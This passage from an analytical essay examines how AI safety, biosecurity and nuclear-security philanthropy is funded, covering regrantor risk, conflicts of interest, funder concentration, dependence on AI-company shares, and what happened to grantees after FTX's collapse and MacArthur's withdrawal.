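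| Harm, in multiples of the typical error | Chance that a single grantor funds it | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

Adding grantors therefore does little to help plainly terrible projects get funded. The danger comes from projects whose harm is modest or hard to see, and how hard it is to see depends on how much grantors know about the subject. If they know so little that their typical error doubles, a project in the second row moves to the first, and its chance of getting money rises from 21% to 82%.

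One remedy is for grantors to be more cautious when many others could fund the same project. If projects are neutral on average and vary as much as the grantors' errors do, each of two grantors should fund a project only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54 on this scale. With four grantors, the threshold rises to 1. Grantors could also pool their information or hold a majority vote, which does even better in the model. But a vote would defeat much of the purpose of regranting, because it would also block good projects that only one grantor supports.

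The reason a project has no other funders matters a lot. If nine well-informed people have considered it and refused, a tenth should worry that they were right. But if nobody else has heard of it, there are no refusals to learn from, and regranting exists partly to find such projects.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support them. Much progress has come from dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed, and under Bostrom and colleagues' principle, Daniel Ellsberg probably should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that past societies were so hostile to independent thinking that a push to act alone may have done good overall,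 and that scientists today, who win prizes for being first, need that push much less.

### Why biology is different

A bad AI safety grant usually just wastes money, but a bad biology grant can do permanent harm. Cancelling a project's remaining payments doesn't undo the publication of a way to make a virus more dangerous. A small budget doesn't limit the harm much, because gathering scattered research into one dangerous paper might cost only a few months' salary.

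Biologists have sometimes given up the freedom to act alone on risky research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had settled how to do it safely, and they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year. In the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. Both arrangements worked only because nearly everyone who could have gone ahead took part. A regrantor can undo this kind of restraint by funding work that others have agreed to avoid.

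Regrantors also tend to know less about biology. Only 11 of the Future Fund's 168 regrants, worth about $1m, were for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe, and most of Manifund's regrantors work on AI. Some grants cover both fields. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $190,000 of Manifund money to support a set of about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, covering cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The set became a standard test of whether researchers have removed such knowledge from an AI model. The grant was valuable, but deciding which questions are safe to publish takes expertise that few regrantors have.

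### Funding friends and colleagues

Regrantors find projects through people they know, so they often fund those people. Manifund encourages this to some extent. It would rather see Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, fund students he has supervised at MATS than fund MATS itself, because the students have less money and are less visible. A supervisor knows a student's ability better than almost anyone, but also has more reason than most to be generous.

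When Manifund launched its programme, Chen and his wife, who was building the website, each had a $50,000 budget. A commenter thought this looked close to corrupt, given her lack of experience. Chen replied that they needed to make real grants to build a good tool, and that they had told the main donor in advance. His wife partly agreed with the criticism but thought that using the site had made it better. She later became one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus.

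Other commenters were more worried about who was missing. Chen agreed that the first group was far too concentrated in the US and the San Francisco Bay Area. A regrantor in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on what he funded, and argued that a range of knowledge and opinions mattered more than geography.

Some conflicts of interest involve regrantors' employers. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both work at Anthropic, were two of the three regrantors who gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023. The money came from Manifund's donors, not Anthropic, but some of Apollo's early support still depended on people at a company whose models it has since tested before release. Grantees can also become regrantors. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, received Manifund money before getting a regranting budget in 2025. In a small field, the same people could easily end up taking turns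 funding each other.

Keeping regrantors' names secret, as the Future Fund did, adds to the advantage of applicants who already know a regrantor. But commenters on the fund's update feared that a public list would bring a flood of requests and flattery, and would let people with harmful projects search for the most easily persuaded regrantor.

### Keeping mistakes small

The simplest protection is to check each grant before the money goes out. If a reviewer catches four out of five harmful grants, the 40% risk from ten grantors falls to 8%. The Future Fund's staff looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They rejected a few proposals and thought their caution might have blocked some good ones. Manifund reviews every grant before releasing the money and can veto any grant, but defers strongly to its regrantors. It lets them fund their own projects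 but reviews those grants more carefully.

A reviewer with a veto brings back some central control, but it is much narrower than a foundation's. The reviewer only has to judge that a project seems safe and legitimate, not that it is the best use of the money.

Manifund also relies on openness: anyone can read a regrantor's reasons and object, and donors can see who has chosen well. Public reasons can also help grantees. Manifund thinks early comments from Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Kidd and another regrantor had added their own money partly because Hubinger liked the project, so the three public endorsements may be less independent than they seem. Openness is also a poor safeguard for dangerous biology, and Manifund tells people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

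Small grants limit the waste when a regrantor chooses badly, and a funder can stop refilling the budget of someone who keeps doing it, though only after the bad grants have been made. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, it had already paid the same person a speculation grant.

Rewarding results can encourage reckless grants. A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of speculation grants pointed out that a grantor may gain a lot if a project succeeds spectacularly but lose no more than the original grant if it does terrible harm. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of returning $600,000 to the grantor's budget and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The average return is $60,000, so a grantor who wants a bigger budget should make the grant even if the project would do more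 harm than good. The fund could fix this by deducting more than the cost of a harmful grant from the grantor's budget, but its evaluators would first have to recognise the harm.

For biology, it would be safer to review risky grants before paying them. A programme could let regrantors decide alone on travel, salaries and policy research, but require a second person with the right expertise to approve any work that might reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

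## Whether the additional money is independent

The forty speculation grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund share a single donor. The whole field could be in a similar position if its new funds and grant rounds mostly give applicants more ways to seek money from the same few donors. Whether the additional money is independent depends on how much each donor gives and whether the donors are likely to stop giving at the same time, not on the number of funds and rounds.

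### Counting funders by size

The effective number of funders, one divided by the sum of each funder's squared share of the money, gives large funders a lot of weight. If one of four funders supplies 70% of the money and the others supply 10% each, the effective number is only 1.9.

If each row of Manifund's AI safety bulletin of 1 November 2026 counts as one funder, the effective number of funders rises from about 1.85 in 2025 to about 3.0 on the giving expected for 2026, as Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. This means the thirteen rows for 2026 are about as concentrated as three funders of equal size.

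New small funds barely change the figure. Ten more funds the size of the Transformative AI Fund, at $4m each, would raise it only from 3.03 to 3.16. As long as Coefficient supplies 54% of the money, the figure can't go above 3.4, however many other funders there are. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250m has a larger effect. Without it, the 2026 figure would be 2.4, so it accounts for about half of the improvement since 2025.

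This row is also one of the least certain. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130m of grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The $250m is Manifund's guess at the full-year total. The Foundation also has a goal of $1bn in a year across all its programmes, but that counts approved agreements, not money paid out.

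Most of the other large figures for 2026 have problems too. Longview's target is $200m, but it directed about $75m to all causes in 2025. Macroscopic's $100m is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. Astralis had raised a little over $60m of its $100m by August. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1bn as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient expects to commit more than that to AI safety alone. By 1 November outsiders could trace only about half of the $1bn, with $287m in the public grant lists and about $240m that Coefficient had announced elsewhere.

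The table shows how much these doubts matter.

| Change to the 2026 figures | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.0 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives $130m | 58% | 2.8 |
| Longview directs $100m | 57% | 2.8 |
| Both of these, and Macroscopic gives $50m and Astralis $60m | 65% | 2.3 |
| $150m of Coefficient's $1bn goes to biosecurity | 50% | 3.4 |

A range of 2.3 to 3.4 is wide, but even the bottom of it is better than 2025.

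### Money that passes through several vehicles

These calculations treat every row as a separate source, which isn't quite right. Moskovitz is paying $29m in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round. When Lightcone Commons launched, he also planned to put about $5m into its first round, and $10m over the first year if it went well. Moving the $29m and the $5m to Coefficient's row, and dropping BlueDot's row because Coefficient helps to pay for it, lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.8. The change is small only because Coefficient's row was already so large.

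However, some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and counting them separately raises the effective number. Tuna told Stanford PACS that more outside donors "are joining all the time". If they supplied a fifth of Coefficient's AI safety money this year, in many small amounts, the effective number would rise to about 4. A fifth is probably much too high, since outside donors have mostly given to global health.

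Overlaps can matter much more to an individual grantee. Suppose a group receives $300,000 from Coefficient, $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from BlueDot. It appears to have three funders and an effective number of 2.6. But Moskovitz supplied 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, and at least 36% of what BlueDot has raised came from Coefficient. If the group's grants reflect those proportions, Moskovitz and Tuna's money makes up about 71% of its income, and the effective number falls to 1.8.

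Good Ventures' grants database records $25.6m in general support for BlueDot over three years. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71m in total. BlueDot also offers to introduce new organisations to later funders, including Coefficient and Longview. A founder who moved from a BlueDot grant to a Coefficient one could feel that they had won over a second funder, even though most of their money still came from the same fortune.

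At Longview, Good Ventures' money pays for staff. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a grant of almost $16m for operating costs, and *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* records another $4m. Good Ventures also reports giving $500,000 over two years to support Carl Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking. Moskovitz and Tuna have therefore put more than $20m into an organisation that many grantees would think of as an alternative to Coefficient.

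Longview's dependence on Good Ventures is less serious than it sounds, because Longview's donors own the money it recommends giving away and would still have it if Good Ventures stopped funding Longview's operations. If $20m of operating support over a few years helps bring in $75m a year from other people, the field has more sources of money. Longview has also been willing to raise money for research on digital minds when Good Ventures was not. But donors who rely on Longview's specialists would have to find another way to pay them if the support ended, and Longview has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient.

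Founders Pledge is in a similar position. Open Philanthropy granted it $4m over two years, according to the record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*. That is about $2m a year, more than the $1.68m that Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave away in 2025, although the grant supports the organisation's work on every cause.

Open Philanthropy was once much more involved in EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund for building the effective altruism movement. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records $7.8m in February 2022 for the two funds to give away. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $3.15m for grants and operating expenses, and Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* lists a further $5.0m. The three amounts total about $16m.

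The chairs of both funds had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and EA Funds announced in August 2023 that they would step down as chairs. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the two funds' budgets over the previous year and all of EA Funds' operating budget. Someone who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund to support a judgment independent of Open Philanthropy's was therefore adding to a fund that Open Philanthropy partly financed and that one of its employees helped to distribute.

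To help the funds become independent, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar they raised from other donors, up to $3.5m per fund over six months. A fund had to raise $1.75m to receive the full match, and Open Philanthropy would then have provided two thirds of the combined $5.25m. The Long-Term Future Fund reached the limit by late December. The match gave other donors a strong reason to contribute, but while it lasted Open Philanthropy was probably still the fund's largest donor.

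Smaller funders overlap as well. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, where its $2.77m in grants this year equals 39% of all donations on the platform. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its last few million dollars through Lightcone Commons. These amounts hardly affect the field's totals, but the overlap makes small funders look more numerous than they are.

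### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Two completely separate funders can still lose their money for the same reason. In catastrophic-risk philanthropy, the most obvious shared risk is a fall in the value of AI companies.

Moskovitz, Tallinn and FTX all invested early in Anthropic, and at different times they were three of the largest sources of money for reducing catastrophic risks. FTX's grantees did not benefit from its stake. After the company collapsed, its Anthropic shares, which had cost $500m, sold for $884m, and Fortune (2025) reported that the proceeds went towards repaying customers. A grantee usually has no claim on a failed donor's investments, even if they have done well.

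Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* values the Anthropic stake that he and Tuna moved into a nonprofit in 2025 at $500m, less than the $600m or more they donated that year. They moved it so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the $500m reflected Anthropic's $183bn valuation of late 2025, the stake would have been worth about $4bn when the company listed at $1.5tn, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Moskovitz and Tuna have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so it is unclear how much of Coefficient's future giving depends on it.

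Tallinn seems more exposed. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and says the amount he gives is correlated with his wealth. Asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators couldn't make all the grants they wanted to, he mentioned shares that are hard to sell and the price of cryptocurrency. His cryptocurrency gives him some protection if AI shares fall, but its price also swings widely.

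The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a large stake in one company. The Anthropic staff who may become major donors are in the same position. Eric Schmidt's fortune comes from Google, which owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the flotation, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). Macroscopic invests in for-profit companies in the areas it funds, so it may be exposed to AI companies too. Nobody outside Longview, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund can say how exposed their donors are. Astralis's gift policy excludes employees of the major AI companies but not ordinary investors, who could own many AI shares.

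Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for about 71% of the giving expected in 2026. If a crash in AI shares hit all three so badly that they behaved like one funder, the effective number of funders would fall from 3.0 to 1.9, almost the same as in 2025. This is an extreme assumption, especially for Moskovitz, who has other wealth, but it shows how much of the recent improvement depends on these funders not losing money at the same time.

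Tallinn argues for holding the shares anyway. He says his philanthropy is needed more if AI advances faster, which is also when shares in AI companies should do best. A safety funder with AI shares would then have the most money when the danger was greatest, and less if AI disappointed and there was less to worry about.

This works only if share prices follow the danger fairly closely. A company can fail while the technology keeps improving. Anthropic has committed to spend $451.6bn on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to UNN. If its income didn't keep up, its shareholders could lose a great deal, while rivals would presumably go on building powerful systems. Tallinn also concedes that his policy works badly if AI advances very quickly, because he might not be able to sell private shares in time. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's shareholders now that the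 company is public.

### What Anthropic's flotation has released so far

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created enormous paper wealth. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112bn at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75bn at the same price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Manifund's entire table totals less than $2bn for 2026.

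Very little of this money is available yet. The founders sold about $1.96bn of shares between them, or $280m each before fees and taxes. Bourgi (2026), in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*, calculates that each sold only about 1.4% of what they owned. They may keep some or all of the proceeds. According to the company's filings, the 80% pledges are revocable and not legally binding, so a founder could give less.

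Many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with non-voting shares of its own. This should encourage giving, but the match loses value whenever the donated shares do.

The value of all these promises depends on a single share price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7bn, which would have made the seven pledges worth roughly $21bn. Ten months later the pledges were worth more than five times as much. On the first day of trading the shares rose 17%, taking the pledges to about $131bn. Within a week the share price was just below the $83 offer price. By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, and the pledges were worth around $160bn.

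A grantee can't plan around numbers like these, because even if the founders keep their word, they might give the money over decades or mostly to other causes. People who work at Anthropic could eventually provide several fortunes as large as Moskovitz's. They could make their decisions separately, which is a real gain, but for the next few years most of them will own the same asset.

### When funders leave together

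Suppose four funders each supply a quarter of a group's income, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they leave for unrelated reasons, the group has a 5.2% chance of losing at least half its income that year and a 0.01% chance of losing all of it.

Now suppose that half of each funder's risk of leaving comes from one shared shock, such as a crash in AI shares, which would make all four leave. The shock has a 5% chance in any year. In a year without it, each funder has about a 5.3% chance of leaving for its own reasons, which keeps its overall risk at 10%.

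| Funding | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four equal funders, separate risks | 34% | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| Four equal funders, half the risk shared | 23% | 6.5% | 5% |

The group loses 10% of its income on average in every row, so having more funders doesn't reduce the expected loss. Instead, it replaces a rare disaster with more frequent setbacks that the group can probably survive. The shared shock undoes much of that benefit because it raises the chance of a total loss from almost zero to one in twenty, although the chance of losing half the income rises only from 5.2% to 6.5%.

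The example may overstate the danger of a shared shock, because a fall in share prices rarely destroys a donor's whole fortune. Someone who gives away $1bn a year from a $20bn fortune could keep giving the same amount after the fortune halved. If the shock made all four funders halve their grants instead of leaving, the 5% chance of losing everything would almost disappear, although the chance of losing at least half would still be 6.5%. Funders who give only a small part of their wealth each year are therefore safer than the last row implies, but that row may be more accurate for Tallinn, whose giving follows his wealth.

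The example also understates the risk because its funders all give the same amount. If one funder supplies 54% of a group's income, as Coefficient does for the field, and three others share the rest, the chance of losing at least half is back to 10%, because only the largest funder has to leave. The other three still give the group useful protection against losing everything, but not against a very large cut.

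Besides share prices, a scandal in effective altruism could make several funders leave together, because many of them have links to the movement. Deals between funders can also link their decisions. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn's $10m for the first round was conditional on $10m from other funders, so if enough of the others had dropped out, his money could have been lost too. A condition like this is a good way to attract new donors, but the grantees' two sources of income are then no longer independent.

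### Different judgements about the same money

Even if most funders owned the same shares, they could still disagree about what to fund. That disagreement would be enough to help an applicant whose main problem is that Coefficient's staff don't like the proposal. A crash would hurt everyone, but until then the applicant could seek money elsewhere.

There is good evidence that shared investments don't produce shared opinions. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but his published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the company's value. He was also the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which many projects received all their money from one track.

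In the 2026 round, the fund expected its Freedom Track to direct between $2m and $4m, but the track directed $31.22m, about half of the round and more than twice as much as the Main Track. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all of the money. A prediction of the grants based on the two men's investments, or even on the fund's own forecast, would have been badly wrong.

Owning shares can still affect people in ways they don't notice. The writer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour, and Tallinn has said that the risk of appearing to endorse the company also made him hesitate. The problem is probably worst for work that could directly damage one company, such as testing its models or campaigning for rules it opposes. Groups doing this work have more reason than most to look for donors with no stake in the company.

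New donors also won't necessarily bring new opinions. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a research nonprofit, told KSL that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than those with the few Anthropic employees he has met. If thousands of new donors follow the same few advisers, applicants will still depend on the judgement of a few people. Mowshowitz similarly worries that the new donors will give large sums to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes".

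Coefficient is well placed to be one of those advisers, partly because of its personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth and that he saw a great deal of room for other approaches, but Coefficient's role depends on the donors as much as on him.

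New donors who follow Coefficient's advice would make funding more secure for its current grantees, but a group that Coefficient has turned down would gain more if Moskovitz gave more of his existing fortune to evaluators who disagree with Coefficient.

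## What happens to grantees when a funder leaves

Since 2021, two large funders have left catastrophic-risk philanthropy. FTX's Future Fund disappeared within days in November 2022. The MacArthur Foundation announced at the start of 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, and withdrew over about three years. Together, the two cases give some idea of how much of the lost money other donors replaced and how long that took, though neither shows how the same grantees would have done with more funders.

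### The Future Fund's collapse

The Future Fund had awarded $160m by 1 September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). About $90m of the promised money would never reach grantees, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. If the fund awarded little more between September and November, over half of its grant money never arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $18.1m in all of 2022, a fifth of the missing sum, so a fund of that size could not have covered the loss.

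Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sue to recover some of its earlier payments, so that creditors get a fairer share of what is left. This is called a clawback. Bloomberg's source said that millions of dollars of the Future Fund's grants had come from a bankrupt FTX subsidiary.

1Day Sooner, the pandemic preparedness group, received $350,000 from the Future Fund in August 2022 and still hadn't spent it when FTX failed. The group was afraid to use the money, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to do so. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from North Dimension, one of more than 130 companies in the bankruptcy, and might have to repay that as well.

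Other biosecurity grantees lost future payments. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had used a grant from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, to assemble a team to report on pandemics and biosecurity. The foundation put on hold the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other resources if necessary, a promise that a small group with one funder could not have made. HelixNano, a start-up with a $10m award for a universal Covid vaccine, could look for investors instead.

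Two organisations had avoided the problem by turning the Future Fund down. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, declined $485,000 for research on bioweapon security. Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems, declined $7.5m before finishing its checks. Neither would say why. A group with other income can refuse money more easily, so having several funders may protect it before one of them fails as well as afterwards. Still, most grantees had little chance of spotting the fraud at FTX. Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had far more resources to investigate the company, and both invested in it.

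### Who replaced the money

Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, announced emergency funding on 13 November, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy followed with a call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, for affected grantees working on biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism movement.

Open Philanthropy's call for applications covered people whose grants had never arrived and those who had the money but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it. Groups with plenty of runway could also apply. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer most applicants within six weeks and urgent ones sooner. According to one applicant, it asked people on the form to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new.

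However, Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications to replace lost grants. It would judge them by the same standard as any others, though it would give some weight to stability. It also expected to raise that standard. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains that its spending and the number of people seeking money had both been growing even before the collapse.

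Open Philanthropy also paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future. It announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, about eleven weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. During the pause, even groups that had never taken money from FTX would have found it harder to get a new grant from the field's largest funder.

One commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee to cover clawbacks, which might cost little and would let grantees spend the money they already had. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this. Another commenter pointed out that a guarantee can encourage lawsuits, because a creditor who might not bother to sue a student with no savings would have a good reason to sue if a rich foundation had promised to pay. Replacing the grants of people who wanted to return their money avoided this problem but meant paying the full amount even where a lawsuit was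 unlikely.

It is hard to tell how much of the $90m Open Philanthropy replaced. An Open Philanthropy grant page records $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other careers or projects, but it lists grants to organisations separately. Five months after the call, a reader asked how many grants the programme had made and how large they were, but nobody answered in the comments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund could also respond quickly, through speculation grants. Its giving rose by $24m between 2022 and 2023, but its published totals don't show how much of the increase went to former FTX grantees. Even if all of it did, which is very unlikely, it would have covered only about 27% of the unpaid grants.

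Grantees couldn't necessarily rely on pooled funds instead. In a post on 6 December 2022 that linked to Open Philanthropy's call, someone asked why the EA Infrastructure Fund, a pool for building the effective altruism movement, seemed to have stopped paying grants it had already approved. A grantee who had applied to a second funder as a precaution could have had payments from both frozen in the same month.

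1Day Sooner survived, and Open Philanthropy is now its anchor donor. Its case shows both the benefit and the risk of being rescued by a large funder. For example, a group funded half by FTX and half by Open Philanthropy could keep its staff if a larger Open Philanthropy grant replaced the FTX money, but it would then have one funder instead of two.

### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work

MacArthur had funded nuclear security since the 1980s. By its own estimate, it supplied around 45% of the philanthropic money going to civil society groups in the field, most of them American. MacArthur left even though its assets had grown significantly, as Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, notes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. The foundation had recently concentrated on reducing the world's reliance on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, but outside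 evaluators could not see clearly how this strategy would achieve its long-term goals.

The nuclear field was already shrinking. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting-site question, quotes annual totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a grants database.

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues, in millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
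| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Funding fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had announced its exit, so the exit can't explain most of the decline. Some of the decline may be an artifact of the database. If it counts a multi-year grant in the year of the award, a few large grants could make 2018 funding look unusually high. The most recent years may also be missing grants that funders had not yet reported.

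The field lost roughly $15m a year if MacArthur had been supplying 45% of the 2020 total, or roughly $26m a year if it had been supplying 45% of the average for 2016 to 2020.

Unlike FTX, MacArthur could prepare its grantees. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* describes 42 final grants, worth over $30m in total, between 2020 and 2023. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $7.5m a year, or between 30% and 50% of its estimated normal giving. Grantees interviewed in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* were grateful for how staff had guided them through the exit, and some had received help finding other funding.

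MacArthur was still pursuing its own priorities with these grants as it left, so a group that had relied on it for salaries and rent might get nothing if its work didn't fit them. The largest share of the early money, $9.2m, went to six partnerships for continuing dialogue on nuclear issues, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Nine of the final 14 grants were for bringing a wider range of people into the field, including one to the Ploughshares Fund, which makes grants itself.

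Nuclear groups struggled despite the warning and the final grants. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that of the fields MacArthur was leaving, theirs faced the most acute problems, partly because it had so few other funders. Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the withdrawal "will prove and is proving disruptive".

### The new nuclear funders

Longview, Founders Pledge and others have since brought new money into the field. Founders Pledge gave about $690,000 in 2025 to three mainly nuclear projects: research on how to end a nuclear war, a dialogue between American, Chinese and Russian experts, and crisis diplomacy.

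Longview and Founders Pledge founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025 with the Carnegie Corporation and PAX sapiens. The consortium is meant to let funders share the cost of projects too large for any one of them. The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Sweden, joined in January 2026.

The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The members chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44m, an average of about $453,000 each, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The grants include $600,000 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how countries could verify compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space, and $473,500 for an estimate of China's nuclear programme based on public sources.

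Eleven of the 12 projects had more than one funder. The table shows how many projects each member supported and the total value of those projects. The values overlap because members shared the cost.

| Funder | Projects supported | Total value of those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 10 | $4.55m |
| Carnegie Corporation | 8 | $4.27m |
| PAX sapiens | 5 | $1.66m |
| Founders Pledge | 1 | $0.44m |
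| Other funders, not named | 10 | $4.55m |

Membership is a poor guide to how much each funder paid. Founders Pledge contributed only about $40,000 to a $440,000 project by Inter Mediate, which specialises in private diplomacy. Carnegie has funded nuclear work for decades and would probably have spent some of its share on the field anyway, so not all of the $5.44m is new money.

Even if all of it were new, one such round a year would replace only about a fifth to a third of what MacArthur probably gave. Longview also makes other nuclear grants, and it estimates that philanthropists now spend about $45m a year on the field, which suggests that funding has risen from its low point in 2021. But that is still well below the recorded totals for 2017 and 2018, and Longview may define nuclear work differently from the database.

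Some of the new money is also less flexible. MacArthur had given many groups core support, which they could spend on any operating expense, while the consortium pays for projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) allows applicants to build on existing work only if they make a meaningful advance, and limits indirect costs such as rent and administration to 15%. A group that wins a project grant could therefore still struggle to pay its director.

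The second call offered between $50,000 and $1m for up to three years. Applications closed on 29 May 2026, and the consortium expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter. All members read the initial applications, and any member can fund a project on its own even if the consortium doesn't select it, which should help groups that appeal to only some funders. An applicant who has lost a funder can therefore reach at least five others with one short application.

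### Whether a large funder is a better buffer

FTX's grantees lost their funding without warning, but within weeks many could ask another funder to replace it. MacArthur's grantees had years of warning, but the consortium's first awards came five years after the announcement. The difference was probably that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund much the same work as FTX and had the staff and money to do it. Other funders cared about nuclear work, but they didn't make up for MacArthur's departure.

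The risk that a funder will leave is a good argument for having at least one very large funder. If ten small funders each commit nearly everything they have, none of them can rescue another's grantees. In an emergency, the amount of uncommitted money matters more than the number of funders. A funder with a large reserve can also assess groups it already knows much faster than a new donor could.

The argument is weaker than it looks because nobody has published the total that Open Philanthropy gave to FTX's grantees, and its help depended on its own opinion of their work. A group that had gone to the Future Fund because Open Philanthropy disliked its approach would have been the least likely to get a replacement grant. A small independent funder with a modest reserve could have been more useful to that group than a large one.

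If a large funder leaves, its grantees have to rely on other funders to replace the money. By Manifund's figures, AI safety funders other than Coefficient expect to give about $850m in total in 2026, so they would have to more than double their giving to replace Coefficient's $1bn. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders have enough money to fill the gap, but they would have to be willing to do so and then find people to choose the grants.

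Smaller funds can also keep reserves. The Founders Pledge fund held $7.46m on 3 December 2025, more than four times what it gave away that year. The balance was high because about three quarters of all the money the fund had ever raised came in during 2025, not because it was saving for emergencies. Founders Pledge planned to spend most of the balance over the following quarters. A pool could, however, deliberately hold back part of its money for emergencies. A reserve of that size would have covered only about 8% of FTX's unpaid grants, but it could keep about fifteen groups going for six months if each needed $1m a year.

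### What studies of other charities have found

Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits with several kinds of income are financially healthier, and their findings conflict. *Meta-Analysis for Nonprofit Research* (Hung and Lu, 2023) summarises two meta-analyses from 2019.

Hung and Hager's review of 40 studies, with 296 estimates, found a small positive link between diversification and financial health. Lu, Lin and Wang reviewed 23 studies, with 258 estimates, and examined two aspects of financial health separately. They found a small negative link between diversification and financial capacity, the resources a charity has to work with and grow. On average, they found no detectable link with vulnerability, which is roughly how easily a financial shock could force a charity to cut its services. The vulnerability finding is more important for a group worried about losing a funder.

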